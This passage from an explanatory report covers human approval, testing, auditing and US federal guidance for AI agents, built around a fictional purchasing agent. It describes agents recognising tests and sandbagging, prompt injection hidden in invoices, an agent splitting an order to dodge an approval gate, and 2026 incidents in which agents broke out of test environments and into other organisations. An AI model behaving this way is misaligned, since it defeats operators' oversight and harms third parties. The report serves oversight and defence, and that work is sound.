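The lower threshold looks manageable only if reviewers click as quickly as Yan's participants, who approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. Checking the payments properly would take more than three people working six hours a day. A single reviewer with six hours would have 90 seconds for each payment. The higher threshold leaves plenty of time, but the fraudulent €4,800 invoice never reaches the reviewer.

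Manheim and Homewood suggest a measure for such cases that multiplies coverage (the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer), detection (the share of those that the reviewer recognises) and remediation (the share of those that the company can still put right). Remediation here is 100%, because the payment has not yet left. If a €500 threshold sends 90% of frauds to a hurried reviewer who recognises 20% of them, it stops 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all frauds. If a €5,000 threshold sends 20% of frauds to an unhurried reviewer who recognises 80% of them, it stops 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

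Moving the threshold barely helps here. A better option is to keep the €5,000 limit and also send the reviewer every payment to a new account. If that adds four payments a day, the careful checks take two hours in total. The reviewer then sees every fraud that depends on changed bank details and, at the assumed detection rate, stops 80% of them. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a company should choose its triggers by the type of danger as well as the amount.

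### Graduated autonomy

Even with better triggers, nearly every payment that reaches the reviewer will be legitimate. After some months, the company may want to drop more approvals. Under graduated autonomy, an operator relaxes approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. The company might approve every payment at first, then only large or unusual ones, and later check a sample of completed payments. It would tighten the rules again after a serious error or a change of model, since the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

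Proving reliability takes as many trials here as in any other test. To be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the company needs about 30,000 payments without an error, which takes 75 working days at 400 a day. Even then, later payments may go wrong more often, because a fraudster will try something that wasn't among those 30,000.

The record also has to consist of checked results, because a long run of approvals doesn't prove that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A company that loosened its controls because of approvals given for those reasons would be treating its reviewers' inattention as evidence about the agent.

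The main objection to graduated autonomy is that it reduces the attention people need to catch rare failures. The argument goes back at least to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need to take over when the automation fails. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who said they checked an AI system's work at first but stopped thinking about it once it was doing well, and another who said their coding skills were getting rusty.

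The experiment gives the objection some support. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only one of 11. A single success may therefore have undone the effect of a warning. However, the numbers are very small, and participants resolved silent defects at about the same overall rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). A reviewer would have far longer to relax with an agent that makes one serious mistake in 10,000 payments.

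Defenders of graduated autonomy can reply that requiring approval for every action also wears down attention. Anthropic's testers were being asked to approve each command when their refusal rate fell to 5%. People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference shows that people read the plans, but not that they find 13 times as many dangers in them, since some rejections must reflect a preference for another approach.

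The agent can also help supervisors by asking questions. In Anthropic's data from February, its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but an agent that has accepted a fraudulent invoice as genuine has no reason to ask about it.

The evidence against requiring approval for every action is stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule for relaxing it. The safer way to relax approval is by type of action. In the same February data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, although this estimate came from a model that could not see the customers' whole systems. At that rate, an operator who required human approval only for irreversible actions would face about eight requests per 1,000 tool calls. The operator could leave the other actions to automatic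 checks and later review, and could keep requiring approval for irreversible ones however good the agent's record became.

Feedback may help reviewers stay alert to a failure they may never have seen. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and participants' confidence remained as poor a guide as before. A company could give similar feedback by planting harmless fake invoices with altered account numbers among the real ones and telling reviewers afterwards which they had missed. It would have to do this often if the effect of a warning fades as quickly as the experiment suggests, but it would learn its own detection rate instead of assuming one.

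## How is an agent tested, and who checks the evidence?

Planted invoices measure how well the company's reviewers work. Before the agent can move real money, the company also needs to find out how often the agent will make a mistake that someone has to catch.

### Testing the whole agent

Questioning a model tests its knowledge but doesn't show how the agent will act. Suppose a tester asks the purchasing agent's model whether a buyer should accept new bank details from an invoice, and the model correctly answers no. The agent may still pay the fraudulent €4,800 invoice if it encounters the new account number many steps into a long task, in a form field without the suspicious note, while it is trying to clear a backlog.

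*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to treat a finding about one part of a system as if it covered the whole. This error can make a system seem safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out in pieces inside a harness, and a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk behind strong controls. A useful test therefore runs the model in its real harness, with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

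The tester also has to examine the whole sequence of actions. An agent that makes the correct payment but opens the payroll file along the way has still acted unacceptably. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the agent's reasoning too, because it can reveal unsafe behaviour that happened to cause no harm.

Test results apply only to the configuration the tester examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool, a looser filter or a different safety classifier can materially change the risk. For example, the company might let the agent edit supplier records to save its clerks time. The agent could then change the file that the harness uses to check account numbers, so every earlier test of that check would be out of date. The company may not know about a change, since model providers sometimes run a different version from the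 one a customer requested, as happened in Yang's study.

### From simulation to live use

Testing usually begins in simulation, with a fake bank, fake suppliers and tools that only imitate their effects. Simulation is inexpensive and harmless, and the tester can stage a rare fraud a thousand times. But simulations can be unrealistic. In one that Seah and colleagues describe, the tool for searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't support the site's usual search syntax. Agents kept using that syntax and failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

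Someone also has to decide which situations to simulate. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) had a language model write 1,800 test scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, giving it different amounts of help. They then checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. The scenarios covered 48% of the requirements when the model had a structured map of the industry's roles and rules, and 33% when it had to invent typical users instead.

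Tuan and Sanyal also measured how well the tests detect faults by planting 25 in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. Each of the four sets of scenarios caught between 40% and 57% of them. Twenty-five faults are too few to rank the methods reliably, but a company can use the same technique to find out how much its own tests miss.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, a person or program tries to make the agent fail, perhaps by hiding instructions in an invoice or impersonating a manager. This is the best way to find weaknesses that ordinary cases rarely expose. It doesn't measure how often the agent will fail at work, because the attacker chooses the hardest cases. A clean result is also only as good as the attack, so a report should include how long the testers tried and what they knew about the system. (The test environment needs its own safeguards, as the break-ins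 of July 2026 made clear.)

The next stage is a limited trial. In shadow mode, the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester who didn't know the language could easily have left such names out of a simulation. Under Vietnamese law, the bank would have been liable for the missed matches, rather than the software's supplier.

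After a shadow trial, the purchasing company might let the agent make real payments of up to €100 to ten suppliers, then raise those limits gradually. Testing continues for as long as the agent is in use. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of reviews to the speed of change, with slow-moving matters such as management reviewed once or twice a year, release decisions at each release, and settings continuously.

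### How many clean runs are enough?

The rule that a failure rate *p* takes about 3/*p* clean runs to support also works in reverse. If the agent completes *n* independent test payments without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

(The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.)

The company needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.74/*n*, and the company needs about 474,000 runs to support the same claim.

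| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Working days for the clean runs, at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 7.5 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 75 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 750 |

Collecting enough real payments for the last row would take about three years, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. That makes the assumptions behind the formula more important.

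The runs have to be independent. If a tester repeats 1,000 scenarios 300 times each, and the agent's success depends mainly on the scenario, the 300,000 runs provide little more evidence than 1,000 would, and the bound is about 1 in 330.

The test runs also have to resemble real work. If one payment in 100 involves new bank details, a representative set of 300,000 contains only 3,000 such payments. Handling all 3,000 correctly shows only that the agent mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 payments of this type. The company can learn more by testing the risky type more heavily and then weighting the results by how common each type is.

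Retesting also weakens the result. An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 payments has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300,000 payments. If the company adjusts the agent 14 times without improving it, and runs a fresh test each time, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. An honest report therefore includes the failed versions.

Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. The purchasing agent's ordinary errors may count as everyday risks, but the risk of an agent shutting down a power station would not.

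### When an agent recognises a test

These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, and more test runs don't correct for that.

Seah and colleagues noticed signs that the agent recognized it was being tested in at least seven English-language runs. In one task, an agent had to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It complied, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The agent might have refused a request it thought was real, so this failure may overstate the danger. It is more worrying if an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, since it will then look safer than it is.

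Suppose the agent recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only (1 − *r*) × *n* runs then provide evidence about real use, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*)

If the agent recognises 90% of 300,000 tests, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. In practice the tester doesn't know *r*. Also, *r* may be highest for the most important tests, because an invoice containing a trap looks more like a test than a routine one.

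More realistic tools give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested, which is partly why Seah and colleagues recommend them. Auditors with access to a model's internals can also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. A company without such access can compare the agent's behaviour in simulation and in real work. If the agent mishandles 1% of fake invoices planted among its real work but only 0.1% of the same invoices in simulation, the simulation makes the agent look safer than it is. Matching rates are reassuring, although the agent might have recognised the fakes in both settings.

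### The international joint exercises

Governments have begun to work on these problems together. Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise, also in November 2024, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. A second exercise, in February 2025, tested chat models in several languages.

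The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Every member except the United States took part, although the hacking tests used some software from the US government's testing centre. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

For the fraud and leaks strand, participants translated tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks of three types. Some were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website. The rest were harmless but risky to carry out carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. An agent passed the first type by refusing, the second by ignoring the hidden instruction, and the third by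 asking for clarification or leaving out the sensitive information.

The larger of the two models tested passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%. In the earlier exercise with chat models, the best pass rates had reached about 99%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the larger model.

These figures are poor estimates of how safe agents are. An agent could fail a task just by calling a tool wrongly, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Each combination of model and language had one run of 156 tasks, so a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Some translators changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which broke the tool. Agents also passed some tests by luck, when they copied a hidden instruction without treating it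 as a command. The models are also now well over a year old. Seah and colleagues focused the exercise mainly on testing methods rather than scores, and its results are more useful for that purpose.

Their most important finding is that automatic scoring often disagreed with human judgement. Two other language models scored the agents' behaviour, and human annotators checked the same runs. One model disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. In one case, a model's output noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". With 300,000 runs, even 15% disagreement would leave 45,000 disputed verdicts, far too many to support a claim of one failure in 100,000. Measuring very low failure rates requires a result that ordinary software can verify, such as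 which account received the money.

In the cybersecurity strand, two models attempted hacking puzzles from two public collections, with each puzzle repeated ten times. The choice of collection affected success more than any setting did. In the easier collection, one model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 57%, so a single run can easily mislead. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

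Removing one of the agents' tools made no significant difference, but the tools overlapped, and an agent that lost one could often do the same job with another. The result therefore doesn't show that testers can skip retesting when an agent gains a tool that lets it do something new, such as edit supplier records.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the scoring. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Adan and colleagues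 want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work, so that it could repeat the tests alone.

The network finished its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It does not cover tests of agents, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a particular focus for the network's next guidance.

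### An assurance case for the purchasing agent

Test results become useful when someone connects them to a decision. An assurance case does this by stating a claim about a system, breaking it into smaller claims, and giving evidence and reasoning for each. For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that fewer than one payment in 100,000 goes to a fraudster who has changed a supplier's bank details. A short case for it could look like this:

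| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the harness's account check | A review of the code, and tests of each route to the bank | Someone adds a payment tool that bypasses the check |
| The agent can't edit the supplier file | Permission settings, and attempted edits during testing | The agent shares a key with a program that can edit it |
| The check holds any payment to an account not on file | Tests with altered account numbers | A criminal has already changed the file |
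| A reviewer and a phone call stop 95% of the frauds that the check holds | Results from planted invoices and practice calls | Real frauds are harder to spot than planted ones |
| The system is still the one that was tested | A record of changes and repeat tests | A supplier updates its software without telling anyone |

The 95% comes from the main claim. Suppose one invoice in 100 has new bank details and one in 50 of those is fraudulent, so one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent. To reduce that to one in 100,000, the company has to stop 95% of the frauds. A reviewer who catches 80% reduces the rate only to one in 25,000, so the phone call must stop at least three-quarters of the frauds that the reviewer misses. If the criminal has also changed the phone number on file, the call will reach the criminal, and this part of the case will fail.

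None of these claims depends on the agent's judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of how much "credit" a safety argument takes for the AI's own good behaviour, and this case takes none. It would hold even if the agent recognised every test as a test and accepted every invoice as genuine. Fixed rules can't judge the agent's emails, so a similar case for them would have to rely on tests of the agent itself, which are uncertain.

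A sound argument can also be too narrow. This one covers changed bank details but not duplicate payments, inflated prices or leaked account numbers. The people who wrote it want to deploy the agent and may not look hard for what they left out, so someone else should try to refute it.

### Audits and certificates

An outside auditor can do this with information that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI, covering their computers and management as well as their models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

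| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, logs and staff | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
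| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

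The costs are loose estimates. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached when Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of what the company states, so would probably have accepted Anthropic's mistaken belief that its test machines were offline. An auditor at AAL-2 checks a sample of the company's practices directly and might have found the open connection, but only if the sample included those machines.

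Auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they examine also chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, they would also require audits to be funded by someone other than the audited company. They also want a body to audit the auditors. Audit conclusions would lapse when the system changed materially, though experts don't yet agree on how large a change counts as material.

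A purchasing company can't tell from an audit of the developer whether its own harness works. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate for individual agents that is closer to what the company needs. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is Approved. One that passes between 80% and 95% is Conditional, and a person must review it before it goes into use. An agent that scores lower is Rejected, and the software platform blocks it. The certificate covers one exact combination of code, model and industry rules, and a change to any of them voids it.

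The middle grade is useful because it sends doubtful agents to a person. But a pass rate gives every scenario equal weight, so an agent could be Approved even if its only failure was to pay a fraudster. Small test sets are also weak evidence. Each set in the pilot study had 30 scenarios, and an agent that passed 29 of them would be Approved, although its failure rate on similar scenarios could plausibly be as high as 15%. Tuan and Sanyal require the scenarios behind a certificate to cover at least 95% of the relevant rules, about twice the coverage their best method achieved. They have tested how to generate and judge scenarios, but the part that would block a rejected agent is still a design.

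### What developers disclose

Most companies that buy an agent will never commission an audit, so they depend on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* recorded public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Its researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

No results from the developer's own safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing was found for 23. A system card is a published account of a system's risks and tests. Only four agents had one that covered the agent rather than just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Capability scores had been published for nine agents, often without matching safety results.

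Disclosure was worst for agents that automate office work, the kind a purchasing department would buy, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Their developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent platform, but it didn't publish the methods or results, so a buyer can't tell whether the testers showed the agent a fraudulent invoice.

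The researchers used only public information and tested no agents themselves, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the record. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments. Some developers may share more test results with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, but those customers can't easily compare the results with a competitor's or ask an outside expert to check them.

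## What do United States agencies ask of those who build and run agents?

The US government offers only limited help to a company that can't learn much about an agent from its developer. The main federal documents on agents from 2026 set out a standards programme, security advice for organisations that use agents, and practices for developers whose agents exceed their limits. All are voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the standards programme, and its AI testing centre helped write the practices.

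### A centre with three names

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Longterm Wiki reproduces a list of CAISI's tasks, which included looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour and developing tests with the defence and intelligence agencies. CAISI also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

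*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The change led to the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order uses it much more broadly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order borrows the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

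Agencies had no deadline for the switch and did not have to alter older documents. NIST changed quickly, and by 30 September it had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Other agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Anyone searching federal documents for rules on agents now has to try both "AI" and "superintelligence".

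### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched this programme on 17 February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and its main concern was adoption. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* argues that agents are useful only if they can work with outside systems and internal data. If people don't trust them, or if one company's agents can't deal with another's, the market may split into incompatible parts and grow slowly. The programme has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes as follows:

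| Pillar | What NIST and its partners do |
|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and works with international standards bodies |
| Community-led protocols | NIST looks for obstacles that keep agents from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds secure open-source software |
| Research on security and identity | NIST studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests that buyers can use to compare products |

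The early output was mostly questions. For the standards pillar, CAISI planned meetings, starting in April, about what was holding back adoption in particular industries. For the research pillar, it asked for information on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST asked for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. One reply on security, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and welcomed NIST's plan to write security guidelines for agents. The protocol pillar relies on an existing National Science Foundation programme, so its results will mostly be software written by others.

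The identity work addresses the lack of a deployed standard that lets a bank trace a payment back through a chain of agents to a person. A concept paper can get banks, software firms and security researchers to agree on what such a standard would have to prove, but it doesn't provide one.

Two other NIST projects are closer to what a company could use. Control overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. With an overlay, a company doesn't have to work out which of the several hundred controls matter for an agent. NIST AI 800-4, a 2026 report, describes the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release but sets no requirements.

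NIST was also preparing for failures. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards and frameworks for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented early thinking on this in *AI Incident Management* in May, two months before developers had several incidents to respond to.

### Advice for organisations that use agents

The federal advice most relevant to a company with a purchasing agent is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure. NSA (2026) announced the advice on 30 April.

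The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

| Risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | Poor choices at setup leave gaps | A customer-support agent relies on old permission checks, so an attacker who controls an add-on can reach billing and refunds |
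| Behaviour | An agent does something its owner never wanted | An update agent installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider asked for both |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other vague tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment together, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

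The purchasing scenario shows how the categories overlap. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and it checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. When the attacker gets in through the minor tool, the logs record ordinary actions by a trusted agent, so nobody notices the attack for some time. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its powers for them. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, and a fresh check before each payment could have stopped it.

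Much of the advice applies familiar security rules to agents. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and the system should refuse any agent that isn't on a register. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. A person should review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead. The agencies also recommend graduated autonomy.

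The agencies insist that the designer or operator decide which actions need human approval, and never leave the agent to judge when to ask for it. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, need a person's approval beforehand. Because of approval fatigue, this will work only if such requests are rare.

The agencies' advice on using agents to check other agents needs more caution. They suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and they add human approval to the agents' consensus when the stakes are high. They also suggest using redundant agents to check each other's work. Yang found that AI judges tend to miss the same harmful actions, so three agents that agree a payment is safe may provide little more evidence than one.

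The agencies' broadest and strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a low-value process altogether. Read literally, this would keep the purchasing agent away from real payments. Yet the same document gives detailed advice on high-stakes actions and, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, warns that agents are already at work in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies seem to intend the low-risk rule for organisations that can still wait, and the detailed advice for those that have already gone ahead. They recommend that both groups put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

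### What counts as a control incident?

The April advice covers attackers as well as agents that misbehave by themselves. The next major document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), concentrates on the agents. The agencies published it in October, after a summer in which agents had broken out of several developers' tests. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it says some of it may also suit deployers.

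They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may exist to define the task or to ensure human oversight. They may be implicit as well as explicit, since an operator can't list everything an agent should leave alone. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it.

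A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definitions would apply to the purchasing agent roughly like this:

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a criminal | No | An attacker gave the instruction |
| The agent splits a €9,000 order in two to avoid the approval gate | Yes, if significant | Nobody told it to, and it got round a control |
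| The agent finds a way to edit the supplier file, and a clerk closes the gap before the agent uses it | Near-miss | An incident was foreseeable |
| The agent misreads an invoice and pays it twice | Unclear | The payment was unauthorised, but it may be an ordinary error |

The last case is unclear because the definition refers to what the agent did and doesn't require intention, and because the answer depends on what counts as "significant". The agencies want each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, two developers could grade the same event differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

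Distinguishing control incidents from cybersecurity incidents is useful but can take time. A control incident is one that the AI system causes, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without being told to causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or contacts strangers may cause only a control incident. A company that discovers a strange payment may not know at first whether the agent was following instructions hidden in text. It needs to stop the agent either way, and can classify the incident later.

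### The ten practices

The agencies arrange their advice in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | A weakness from summer 2026 that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | OpenAI's responders had no clear rule for stopping a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Nobody was watching Anthropic's test logs live |
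| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | OpenAI let a run continue after an alert |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | OpenAI resumed tests while the leaders of its response didn't know about the agents' message board |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Organisations that Claude models had broken into hadn't noticed |

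**Prepare.** The first technical controls are least privilege and instructions that state the task's scope and limits. Operators should limit network access, ideally to a short list of approved addresses, and route it through a monitored gateway. Where possible, they should discard each computer after a single task so that agents can't leave notes for one another, and they should block any communication between agents that the task doesn't need. They should also look for places where an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model unobserved.

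The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This expectation is the most important change from a conventional sandbox, which often has to contain a program that does harm by mistake. Operators now have to prepare for a program that actively searches for a way out, so they can no longer accept a gap because it is unlikely to be found by accident.

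The organisational practices include drills, a written policy with automatic responses to defined situations, and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The agencies also want partnerships with independent auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. A cybersecurity firm can trace an intrusion through a network, but it may have little experience of working out why a model attempted one.

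**Detect.** The agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone to monitor and restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely on AI almost entirely, because people can't read the volume of data that tests produce. He is probably right about the volume, but fixed rules can detect a forbidden network connection without AI, and people can investigate those alarms. Monitors also need to be protected and tested.

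**Respond and recover.** Staff need to preserve evidence while they stop the agent. Wiping an infected machine ends the activity but may destroy the only record of how the agent got out. Johnson reports that the agencies want company executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after staff explain the risks. This makes sense for restarts, which can wait for a meeting. But requiring an executive's approval for every pause would be a mistake, because an agent can do a lot of damage while staff try to reach one.

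**Report.** A developer should coordinate with the people and organisations its agent has affected, notify the government, and share information publicly, though all three steps are voluntary. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include victims, through the channel for outside reports and the advice on coordination, but a company can use that channel only if it knows that an agent attacked it and whose agent it was. Most of the other practices concern the developer's own systems. Because the practices are only advice, they give victims no right to be told, see the evidence or receive compensation. A stronger version would set a deadline for telling victims.

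### Who directs CAISSI?

NIST's centre would be an obvious body to check whether developers follow these practices, but its leadership has changed repeatedly this year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that the centre hired a director in April who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

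The White House has also become more involved with the centre. In the spring, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

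Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Going by rough estimates from Brundage and colleagues, that would pay for at most ten moderate audits of leading developers, with nothing left for research or standards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

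Some fear that the centre's findings could be altered, and it has already stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Unpublished tests may still help the government, but they don't assure buyers that a system is safe.

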